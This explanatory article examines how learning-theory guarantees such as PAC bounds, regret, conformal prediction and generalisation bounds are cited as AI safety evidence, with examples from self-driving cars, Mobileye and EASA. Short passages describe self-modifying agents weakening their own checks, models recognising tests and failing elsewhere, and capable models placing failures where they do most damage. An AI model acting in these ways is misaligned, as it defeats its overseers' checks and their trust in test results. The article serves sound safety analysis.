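# How learning-theory guarantees are cited as evidence of AI safety

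## What a learning guarantee states and what a safety claim adds

Learning theory is the part of computer science and statistics that proves how well an algorithm can learn from a given amount of data. A learning guarantee is a theorem that puts a limit on a learner's error, losses or beliefs under stated assumptions. Researchers, companies and public bodies now cite such theorems as evidence that an AI system is safe. But a limit on error is not the same as a claim of safety, and how much the two differ varies considerably from case to case.

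In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that can rewrite its own design, from the features it uses to the rule by which it learns, and that accepts any rewrite it can prove will raise its score. They prove that such an agent can still learn reliably from data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a ceiling on the capacity of the models it can reach by rewriting itself. Capacity here means, roughly, how many different patterns a set of models can fit. In the abstract, they describe the result as "a single boundary for safe self-modification".

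In the theorem, "safe" means that performance on past data remains a good guide to performance on new data from the same source. An agent that learned more and more reliably how to defraud pensioners would still count as safe. The paper also has a result on "finite-sample safety", where safety means falling error. If the agent accepts a rewrite only when its error on held-out data drops by a set margin and its capacity stays under a cap, then with high probability each accepted rewrite lowers its true error. A later version of the paper adds that where data change over time, or depend on what the agent does, its results are "baseline guarantees rather than direct deployment guarantees", a description that also fits most theorems in the field.

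### Sample complexity, regret and convergence

A filter that marks each message to a chatbot as dangerous or harmless can illustrate the vocabulary. A hypothesis is one candidate rule for marking messages, and the hypothesis class, H, is the set of all rules the learner may choose from. The loss scores each mark; the simplest kind, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong mark and 0 for a right one. The distribution is a fixed set of probabilities over all the messages users might send. A rule's error is its average loss over that distribution. Nobody can observe this error, and inferring it from the rule's average loss on the training examples requires an assumption. The usual one is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which is that all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed distribution.

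Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. The standard framework for studying it is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Approximately" refers to a tolerance ε, the highest error allowed. "Probably" refers to δ, the probability that the learner exceeds that error, so the confidence is 1 − δ. Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview* that the learner does not have to find the true rule, only one with a low error.

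The simplest theorem of this kind covers a finite class that contains one perfect rule. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, goes through the proof, which ends in a formula for the number of examples:

n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million candidate rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n comes to 1,682 labelled messages. In the proof, a bad rule is one that errs on more than 1 percent of messages. A bad rule has at most a 99 percent chance of marking one random message correctly, so its chance of marking all 1,682 correctly is at most 0.99 to the power 1,682, or about 5 in 100 million. There are at most a million bad rules, so the chance that any of them marks every message correctly is at most a million times that, or a little under 5 percent. The perfect rule always marks every message correctly, so the learner always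 has at least one rule with no errors to pick. A learner that picks any such rule therefore has, with 95 percent confidence, a rule that is wrong at most 1 percent of the time.

This argument needs both assumptions. Multiplying the chances is valid only because the messages are independent draws from the same source on which the rule will later run. The second assumption, which theorists call realisability, is that the class contains a perfect rule. If it doesn't, there may be no rule with a clean record to find. Without realisability, the corresponding formula in Cuzzolin's paper requires about 350,000 messages instead of 1,680. It also limits only the gap between the learner's rule and the best rule in the class, and that best rule may itself be poor.

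Reducing δ requires far fewer additional messages than reducing ε. Cutting δ from 5 percent to one in a million adds about 1,100 messages, while cutting ε to one in a million brings the total to nearly 17 million. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of |H|. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Wang, Dorchen and Jin want to cap this measure of capacity.

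Regret is defined without assuming a fixed distribution. It is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the fixed policy in a comparison class that does best in hindsight. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the idea with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the square of the difference. The opponent may try to make the learner do badly, and may even see the guess before picking the number. A learner that always guesses the average of the numbers so far still has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, which is about 59 for a million rounds.

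More often the limit grows like √T. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) gives this rate for gradient descent (learning by small downhill steps) on convex losses (those whose graph is a single bowl). Over a million steps, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per step. Because the average shrinks towards zero over time, theorists call such a learner "no-regret", a term that can mislead people reading about safety.

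A learner can have low regret and still lose heavily. Suppose Orabona's opponent alternates between 0 and 1. The best fixed guess is then one half, which loses 0.25 in every round and 250,000 over a million rounds. The learner's total loss is almost the same, and its guess is off by about a half every time. The loss also need not be spread evenly across rounds. In the forum thread *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible*, one participant imagines a model whose regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit, and observes that it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without exceeding the limit. The reply agrees that, in that setting, one would have to run the model 1,001 times to be sure of a good answer.

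The two families of guarantees are closely related. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, a low-regret learner also yields a bound on error on new data, through a step called online-to-batch conversion. The regret theorem itself also holds when the data are not drawn this way.

Convergence means approaching a limit, such as a true belief or an equilibrium, as data or training increases. For example, suppose someone has a secret whole number and reads out its multiples in any order, as long as each one eventually turns up. The learner always guesses the largest number that divides everything read so far. If the secret is 6 and the list begins 24, 12, 36, the guess is 12. Eventually 18 or 6 itself turns up, and the guess drops to 6 and never changes again. The learner reaches the right answer for every secret number and every order. But the person could read out any number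 of multiples of 12 first, so the learner can never tell whether its guess is correct.

The example belongs to identification in the limit, a framework that Gold introduced in 1967 to model how infants might learn a grammar from examples alone. Gold proved that a learner can identify the language only for highly restricted collections of languages, as *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) recounts. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that an easier task is always possible, in which the learner must produce new and correct strings of the language from some finite time on but doesn't have to identify it.

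The formal definition in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) allows that time to depend on both the unknown language and the order of the examples. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, a follow-up with the same main title, counted the examples needed and found the task infeasible even for regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study. Existence results, they write, "do not address feasibility". Some convergence theorems do state how many examples are enough. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), for instance, proves that for a finite collection of languages, a fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection and every order of examples. A reader who sees the word "converges" in a safety argument should first check for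 such a number.

### Five premises between the theorem and the claim

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), by engineers who work on cars, aircraft and robots, separates two kinds of guarantee. An abstract guarantee is proved about a model and its data, while an operational guarantee is a fact about the real machine in its real surroundings. An assumption is the "bridge" between them. If the abstract guarantee and the assumption both hold, the operational guarantee follows. If the assumption fails, the proof is still valid for the model but does not establish the operational guarantee.

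An operational guarantee is not enough to establish a safety claim, because it is about error or regret rather than harm. Stated in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. The theorem's assumptions about data and surroundings hold where the system runs.
2. The quantity under the limit tracks the harm at issue.
3. The errors that the limit permits are tolerable, including the worst of them.
4. The limit is informative at the real sizes of model and dataset.
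5. The system that somebody built is the one the theorem covers.

Any of these can fail while the theorem stays true. With the message filter, the assumptions about data fail when users notice that it blocks certain phrases and write around them. Within a month the messages come from a different distribution, and the 1 percent figure no longer applies. The theorem holds for any distribution, but only if the distribution stays the same.

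Data can show that the assumption fails, but showing that it holds is harder. Li and colleagues class "no distribution shift" as falsifiable because statistical tests can detect a shift that has already happened. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) presents a proof that, when the aim is to learn the true probability, a guarantee that takes the i.i.d. assumption as an axiom is circular, because it assumes what the record of observations was supposed to show. The paper also acknowledges that PAC theory is very useful in practice for working out how much data a machine needs, and it leaves open the possibility of reaching the guarantee another way.

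The theorem limits how often the filter disagrees with the labels, so it limits harm only to the extent that the labels identify harmful messages. Suppose the people who labelled the training messages were in a hurry and judged them by whether they contained swear words. The filter then learns to agree with them 99 percent of the time, as guaranteed, but lets through a politely worded request for help with a nerve agent. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page describing research that the UK government's AI Security Institute would like to see, lists a misspecified reward as one way a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely elsewhere.

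Even with stable data and perfect labels, an error rate of 1 percent on a million messages a day means 10,000 wrong marks a day, and zero-one loss counts them all equally. For a medical system, UK AISI's page gives errors ranging from a typo in a discharge note to a recommendation to take a hundred times the right dose. An average is also a poor measure of harms that later successes can't make up for. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of theorems about agents that learn from reward by trial and error, Steier (2026) writes that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while the algorithm converges. Steier therefore prefers PAC guarantees to regret for such uses, since they concern the policy the learner finally delivers. These guarantees still allow for errors that the policy makes after delivery.

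A less familiar worry is where the errors fall. In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team explained that theorems of the kind it hopes to prove will usually give a success rate of 1 − ε. Learning theory treats the failures as randomly scattered over the data. The team's worst case is a capable model that controls its own failures and places them where they do the most damage. This is far-fetched for a simple filter, which has no goals. But an outsider who searches for messages the filter misclassifies produces much the same effect, and every filter in public use faces such searches.

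Simple arithmetic can show whether a bound is informative, though people rarely publish the calculation. Steier reports that an agent learning from scratch in a small world needs a number of episodes that grows as S·A·H³/ε², where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the tolerance. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to eight billion episodes, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors, even though 1,000 situations is a very small problem. For anyone with only a million episodes, the theorem is true but doesn't help. Skalse notes that the classical bounds for neural networks require far more data than the networks need in practice. In the extreme case, a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to be informative, such as an error rate of at most 100 percent.

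The last premise is about the machine, unlike the premise about data, which was about the world around it. Steier's survey warns that some of its best results assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and that a developer who applies them to features from a deep network gets "misleading confidence". UK AISI's team acknowledges a related limit in its own plans. Learning theory can be used to predict when training will come close to the optimum, but only where everything is convex, and the training of large networks is not. Wang and colleagues' two checks on self-modification work only while the agent leaves them alone, and an agent that is free to rewrite itself may have reason to weaken them. Wang and colleagues call for some outside protection of the checks and do not claim to have solved the problem.

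The premises require different kinds of work. The developer can calculate whether the limit is informative. Monitoring can show that the data have shifted, and for some systems there are tests of fit. Steier describes one for the linear case, in which the developer checks whether the model's errors on held-out data grow with episode length. No comparable check exists for the premises about harm and about tolerable errors. Those are judgements about the use of the system, and a stronger theorem would not help settle them.

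### Verified programs and test results

Two other kinds of evidence often stand next to learning guarantees in a safety argument, and it is easy to take one for another.

Formal verification proves that a program meets a written specification on every input in a stated range. For example, an engineer might prove that a braking controller never accelerates when the car ahead is closer than ten metres, for every sensor reading the model allows. Such a proof uses no sample and has no δ. It does need a specification, which is hard to provide for learned systems. People train a filter for dangerous messages, for instance, when they cannot write down what a dangerous message is. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) raise this difficulty in the title of their paper, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. Verification, from which Li and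 colleagues drew many of their cases, also leaves a gap between model and world, because a proof about a model of a car has to assume that the real car behaves like the model.

A test result, such as the filter's 17 errors on 10,000 messages last Tuesday, records past performance and can be believed without any assumption. Using it to predict future performance requires an assumption about how future messages will resemble Tuesday's. Learning-theory guarantees rest on the same kind of assumption. University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for developers, asks that test data be separate from the training data and cover the situations the system will meet.

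The main practical difference is that a classical learning guarantee applies to a procedure, while verification and testing examine the finished system. The figure of 1,680 messages can be calculated before any messages are collected, and it holds for whichever rule the learner chooses. A developer can therefore use the theorem for planning, but it doesn't take into account anything specific to the filter that was deployed.

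People value these theorems partly because they can cover cases nobody tested. The limit in the guessing game holds for every possible sequence of numbers, including one chosen by an opponent who has read the learner's code. Test data could not establish this because, as Orabona tells students, fixed datasets are not adversarial. The textbook's cautionary example is Adam, a very popular method for training neural networks that turned out to fail on particular sequences of losses. Attempting a correct proof would have revealed the failure, because the proof could not have been completed.

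UK AISI's team presents theorems about learning as a middle option between experiments on today's models, which may be too weak as evidence about far more capable ones, and full formal verification, which may be too hard to achieve at all. The team expects the theorems to form one part of a case for safety, alongside tests of behaviour and studies of a model's internals, and says it is still far from having such a case. This is a very careful way to cite a theorem. The post *online guarantees and ai control* offers a more modest defence. It grants that the models of learning behind such guarantees are crude and that a guarantee does not capture an algorithm's real performance very well, but argues that these models allow precise discussion and that an algorithm with a guarantee is at least a promising candidate for closer study.

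The other advantage of a theorem is that its assumptions are explicit, so critics can see what to challenge. For example, the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper bounded the capacity of each class of models that the agent could reach. That is not enough, because a class containing a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, yet the union of all such classes contains every rule. The revised version bounds the capacity of the union and explicitly warns against the earlier inference. A safety argument based on the general impression of a panel of experts would probably be harder to correct so precisely.

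In practice, the assumptions behind a guarantee are often unclear or unstated. Li and colleagues collected 321 guarantees and 423 underlying assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines. They found that authors rarely state assumptions in a precise and testable form, and seldom make explicit the ones about neural components, which readers would most like to see.

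## Guarantees from test data on rare failures and prediction sets

A test result becomes a guarantee once the developer assumes that test cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). Unlike bounds computed from training data, which are discussed in European aviation guidance, this guarantee does not have to account for how many rules the learner could choose from or how the training went. The argument from test data is therefore much simpler, but it needs a great deal of data when failures are rare.

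### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the message filter from the previous section marks n fresh messages and gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean run like this is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the tester looks for the rate at which the probability has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so:

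p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles 3,000 test messages without a mistake, the tester can rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, because at any higher rate fewer than one such test in 20 would be free of mistakes. In general, the limit is about three divided by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 6 percent.

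The 95 percent describes the method, which would wrongly pass a filter above the limit less than one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this particular filter is below the limit. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, correct another misreading, that three is a reasonable upper limit on the number of future failures. The rule limits the failure rate, but the number of failures varies by chance, so a filter exactly at the limit has about a 35 percent chance of making more than three mistakes in its next n messages.

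To claim a failure rate of at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean trials. A system exactly at that limit would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. If a single failure turns up during the test, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million. Extra confidence is again cheap. Going from 95 to 99.99 percent only triples the data, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) work out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*

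Developers usually fix a system after it fails and then test it again. Because the theorem covers a single, unchanged system, the count of tests must restart from zero. Trying many versions also weakens the result. If a developer tests 20 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one shows no failures. A model that could recognise a test and choose to fail elsewhere would break the assumption. That possibility matters for the UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case.

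### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

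That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars do sometimes kill people, the tester has to estimate the death rate, and an estimate within 20 percent of the truth requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common events require far less driving. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million.

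Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They recommend adding simulation and pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. A larger fleet than the one in their example would shorten testing, since 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about seven weeks and 11 billion in five years. But the human death rate used as the benchmark also changes (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), and the cars' software would change many times over five years.

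### Mobileye's argument from independent subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has proposed a way to need much less data. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a target of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. That is 1,000 times better than the human rate, which they put at one per million hours. They estimate that a direct test would take on the order of a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and that developers would have to repeat it whenever they changed the planning software. (By the rule above, 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours.)

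Their solution treats planning and sensing separately. For planning, they write rules about safe distances and right of way, and prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows them. They propose to test sensing offline, on recordings of human drivers. This assumes that the car's own driving hardly changes what its sensors encounter, an effect they describe as minor for any reasonable driving policy.

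The paper uses learning theory to define what it calls a PAC sensing system. The action that the car chooses from its sensor readings must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be within ε of the best action it could have chosen with perfect information. The introduction presents this as part of the safety guarantee, but in the body of the paper the PAC definition concerns ride comfort, and the safety figure comes from redundancy.

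The redundancy works by majority vote. Three subsystems, each with its own technology, judge whether a situation is dangerous. A subsystem can miss a danger or report a "ghost", a danger that isn't there, and the car as a whole goes wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same type of mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that for any two subsystems, the probability of a joint mistake is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities. If each subsystem makes each type of mistake with probability at most p, the probability that the car goes wrong is then at most:

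6cp²

The 6 comes from multiplying three possible pairs by two types of mistake. With c = 1, a p of about 1 in 77,000 per hour is enough to reach one in a billion. A tester can demonstrate that with about 230,000 hours without a mistake for each subsystem, which matches the paper's "order of 10⁵".

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on c. The paper's introduction states that the method "guarantees" the one-in-a-billion figure with about 100,000 hours of data, but the corollary assumes independence up to the factor c. The paper supports this assumption with examples from physics. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but the paper expects the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there. It concludes that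 approximate independence is "still likely to hold".

Correlation is another way to express the dependence. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if two subsystems have the same small failure rate p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail together with probability of about ρp + p². With a correlation of 0.01, when one subsystem fails, the other fails with it about one time in 100. The table applies this formula to Mobileye's majority vote, keeps the target at one in a billion per hour, and omits the small correction for testing several subsystems at once.

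| Correlation between failures | Highest failure rate allowed per subsystem, per hour | Clean hours needed per subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 77,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 113,000 | 340,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 6 million | 18 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 60 million | 180 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 600 million | 1.8 billion |

Testing the whole car directly takes three billion hours. Testing each subsystem takes about 13,000 times less if the subsystems are fully independent, but only 17 times less if they have a correlation of 0.01.

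This calculation may understate the strength of Mobileye's argument, because it holds the correlation fixed while the subsystems improve. Suppose instead that both subsystems fail only in fog, which covers 1 percent of driving hours, and that they fail independently within the fog. Then c is 100. Since p appears squared in the bound, the tester needs ten times as much data, or 2.3 million hours, which is still far less than testing the whole system directly would take. The argument therefore holds up quite well when the subsystems share bad conditions, but it fails if some cause makes both fail at the same moment, even if that cause accounts for only one failure in 100. A mistake in a map that both subsystems use could be such a cause.

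The reduced dataset can't show which of these is the case. A subsystem at its limit fails about three times in 230,000 hours, so with a correlation of 0.01 the expected number of joint failures is 0.03. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Mobileye collected 34.5 billion miles of road data in 2025, but this data consists of small packets of mapping information from customers' cars and doesn't record whether two sensing subsystems failed together.

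Experiments on actual networks give some reason for concern that they may not fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and objects in tiny photographs. Even when the two networks had different training data and different designs, their errors had a correlation of about 0.6. Training them to fail independently could bring the average correlation to zero, but made them worse at the task. Giving them different views of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not by enough. These toy networks erred on 10 percent or more of cases, and the researchers say the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

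In *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem*, a 2018 Ars Technica article, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar failures would prove independent. He said of the assumptions, "Someone will have to demonstrate they are true in practice." The analyst Sam Abuelsamid pointed out in the same article that the software that combines the subsystems can have its own bugs, which the multiplication leaves out.

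Mobileye's later materials vary in how fully they state the condition that errors be independent. In their slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz write that if the errors are independent, a majority vote turns an error probability of ε into one on the order of ε². Mobileye's safety methodology page simply describes the probability of missing a critical object as "the product" of each subsystem's probability. On another page, *True Redundancy*, the company promises validation with "only tens of thousands of hours" of data, where the common approach needs hundreds of millions.

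In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye claims a "quadratic improvement" from a design that fails only if two subsystems fail concurrently, and describes its new radar as having "almost fully independent failure modes". Requiring two concurrent failures alone does not make the improvement quadratic, because of the term ρp. Many people would call a correlation of 0.01 almost full independence, but it removes most of the saving. The company now presents the independence assumed in 2017 as a property of its product, and gives no measured correlation.

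Mobileye also now claims less on the basis of the failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, write that a long average time between failures is critical but "not sufficient", and add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its sensors differently. Its chief executive, Dolgov, said that the types of sensor are "not backups to each other" and work best in combination, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. A system built that way has no separate failure rates to multiply.

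### Conformal prediction, step by step

Whereas the zero-failure rule gives one number for a whole system, conformal prediction gives each new case a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the message filter now chooses among three labels, "harmless", "fraud" and "weapons", and assigns each a probability. The developer reserves nine messages with known labels, called the calibration set, and wants the prediction sets to contain the correct label 80 percent of the time.

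For each calibration message, the developer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly. If the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85, the developer multiplies 80 percent by 10, the number of messages plus one, to get 8, and takes the eighth score, 0.60, as the threshold. For a new message, the set contains every label that would score 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.93, the set contains only "harmless". If it gives "harmless" 0.48 and "fraud" 0.45, the set contains both, and the developer might send the message to a person.

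The guarantee follows from ranking the new message's score together with the nine old scores. If all ten messages come from the same source, the new message's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places (ignoring ties). The set contains the correct label whenever that score is in one of the lowest eight places, which happens 80 percent of the time. The proof uses no facts about the model, so a poor model gets the same coverage, but generally with larger and less useful sets.

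The 80 percent is an average over both new messages and calibration sets. With nine calibration messages, about one calibration set in 14 gives a threshold whose true coverage is below 60 percent. With 1,000, the true coverage usually falls within two or three percentage points of the target.

Averaging over messages matters more for safety. Suppose that 2 percent of messages are dangerous and the developer asks for 90 percent coverage. The sets can meet this target, as the theorem guarantees, by including the correct label for 92 percent of the harmless messages and none of the dangerous ones, which would make the filter useless for its purpose.

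A developer can fix this by calibrating on each group separately, for example with a threshold based only on dangerous messages. The guarantee then holds within that group, but the group needs enough examples. The minimum is nine for 90 percent coverage, 999 for 99.9 percent, and 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. With fewer examples, only the set containing every label meets the guarantee. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate therefore takes a very large number of examples, as it does under the zero-failure rule.

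Grouping messages cannot give a guarantee for one particular message. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) restate the result that exact coverage for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. They look for achievable guarantees that are weaker than this but stronger than average coverage.

### A robot that asks and a chatbot that deletes

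Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. For example, the robot might be told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and a calibrated threshold selects a set of these actions. The robot acts if the set contains only one action and asks for help if it contains several. For tasks with several steps, the method scores a plan by the step with the lowest confidence, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

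The abstract offers "statistical guarantees on task completion", but conformal prediction guarantees only that the set contains a correct action at the chosen rate. Completing the task also requires the person to answer correctly and the robot to be able to carry out the chosen action. The paper lists as its main limitation that the guarantee assumes the model's text input describes the scene accurately and the robot executes its actions successfully, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that chooses the right bowl and then drops it.

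*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the same idea to factual errors. Its method splits an answer into separate claims, scores the model's confidence in each, and deletes those below a threshold. The threshold is set using answers that people have checked. With a target of 90 percent, at least 90 percent of the shortened answers should contain no false claim, on average over questions like those used to set the threshold. In tests, the method reached targets of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original text.

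The word "guarantee" in the title accurately describes the theorem, but a user would be wrong to read it as a promise about the particular answer they see. The 90 percent is an average that may combine near-perfect answers about famous people with poor ones about obscure diseases. The guarantee also doesn't cover usefulness, since an answer with every claim deleted counts as correct.

Defenders can point out that these methods work with any model, need no retraining and require few checked examples. An average error rate that holds without trusting the model's own confidence is valuable for deciding when to involve a person. The critics mostly want to improve the guarantee. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, object that the filter's reliability can vary with the topic and that it deletes many accurate claims. Their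 version adjusts for such differences and lowers the promised level for an answer when keeping it high would delete too much. One answer might then come with a 90 percent guarantee and the next with 70 percent.

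## Generalisation bounds in European aviation guidance

Guarantees from test data require examples that the developer could otherwise have used for training. A generalisation bound can avoid this, because the developer can compute it from the training data alone. It limits the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. If a network errs on 1 percent of its training images and the bound limits the gap to 2 percentage points, the network errs on at most 3 percent of new images, with the bound's stated confidence.

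The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation rules for the EU. In its March 2024 *Concept Paper*, guidance for developers who want to use machine learning in aviation, EASA asks for generalisation bounds but acknowledges that the known bounds are often too large to be useful for large networks.

### How the bounds are computed

A network may fit its training data because it has learned a pattern that also holds for new data, or it may fit by luck. A lucky fit is more likely when the training procedure can choose from a wider range of networks, so a generalisation bound needs some measure of that range.

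The crudest measure is the number of possible networks. With a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, there are 2 to the power 16 billion possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. The finite-class formula that gave 1,682 messages for the filter now gives 1.1 trillion examples, even assuming that one of the possible networks makes no errors. Without that assumption, limiting the gap to one percentage point takes about 55 trillion examples. With only a million examples, the limit on the gap is about 7,400 percentage points, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

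The VC dimension replaces the count of networks with a measure of what they can do. EASA gives this version of the bound, where d is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples:

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

With d = 10,000, the gap is below 23 percentage points for a million examples and below about 3 for 100 million. If d is more than twice n, the logarithm becomes negative and the formula no longer gives a meaningful limit. Large networks often exceed this threshold because their VC dimension is typically at least as large as their number of parameters.

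Norm-based bounds look at the size of the weights. A network with small weights cannot react violently to small changes in its input, so it has less freedom to fit noise. One of the bounds in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study that the agency commissioned, contains this term, leaving aside constants and logarithms:

s^((L−1)/4) · L^(3/4) · a^(1/4) · w / √n

Here L is the number of layers, s limits how much any layer can stretch its input, a limits the size of the convolutional weights (the small filters that scan an image), and w is the number of outputs of the widest fully connected layer. If s is 10, each additional layer multiplies the first factor by about 1.8, so the bound grows quickly with depth.

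PAC-Bayes bounds measure how far training has moved the developer's choice. Before training, the developer fixes a probability distribution over networks, called the prior. After training, the developer picks a second distribution, the posterior, which is concentrated on networks close to the trained one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two differ. In McAllester's version of the bound:

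gap ≤ √( (KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 · ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) )

With 60,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 limits the generalisation gap to about 20 percentage points, and one of 120,000 limits it to 100. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from the posterior, so a developer who installs a single network needs a further argument to connect that network to the theorem.

### Why large networks are difficult

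In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary image networks on pictures after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks still learned to match the random labels perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures they could do no better than guess, which is a 90 percent error rate with ten classes.

This experiment rules out useful bounds that depend only on the type of network and the number of examples. The same kind of network generalises well when trained on the same number of correctly labelled pictures. Such a bound has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90 percentage points even when the labels are correct. A tighter bound must also depend on the data or the particular trained network.

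Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups, then searched for a posterior that made the PAC-Bayes bound as small as they could. For one network with about 470,000 parameters, they proved an error of at most about 16 percent, compared with a measured error of about 3 percent. The bound was informative even though the network had several times more parameters than training examples. But the task was very easy, and a developer could have established a much lower error by testing the network on a few thousand held-out digits.

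Language models have an advantage here because developers train them on so much text, commonly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. If every token counted as an independent example, even the crude method of counting every possible 16-bit network would limit the gap between next-token error on training text and on new text to about 53 percentage points. Tokens in a document are not independent, so actual proofs need a different argument. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that depends on the number of parameters per token, on how much the loss varies, and on how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored in fewer bits. The bound shrinks as models grow because the last two quantities shrink.

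This bound limits the average loss in predicting the next token of text like the training text. A low loss doesn't make a model safe, since a model could be extremely good at predicting posts on a forum about how to poison people. The bound also doesn't cover later training in how to answer users, or the requests users then make. EASA has listed large language models as a topic for later guidance.

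### From error bounds to hazard probabilities

Engineers usually assign failure probabilities to an aircraft's hardware but not to its software. Hardware wears out and fails at random, whereas software failures come from mistakes already in the program. Regulators instead rely on development assurance, in which the developer follows a demanding process of writing requirements, reviewing code and testing. EASA notes that nobody quantifies the reliability of a given piece of software as such.

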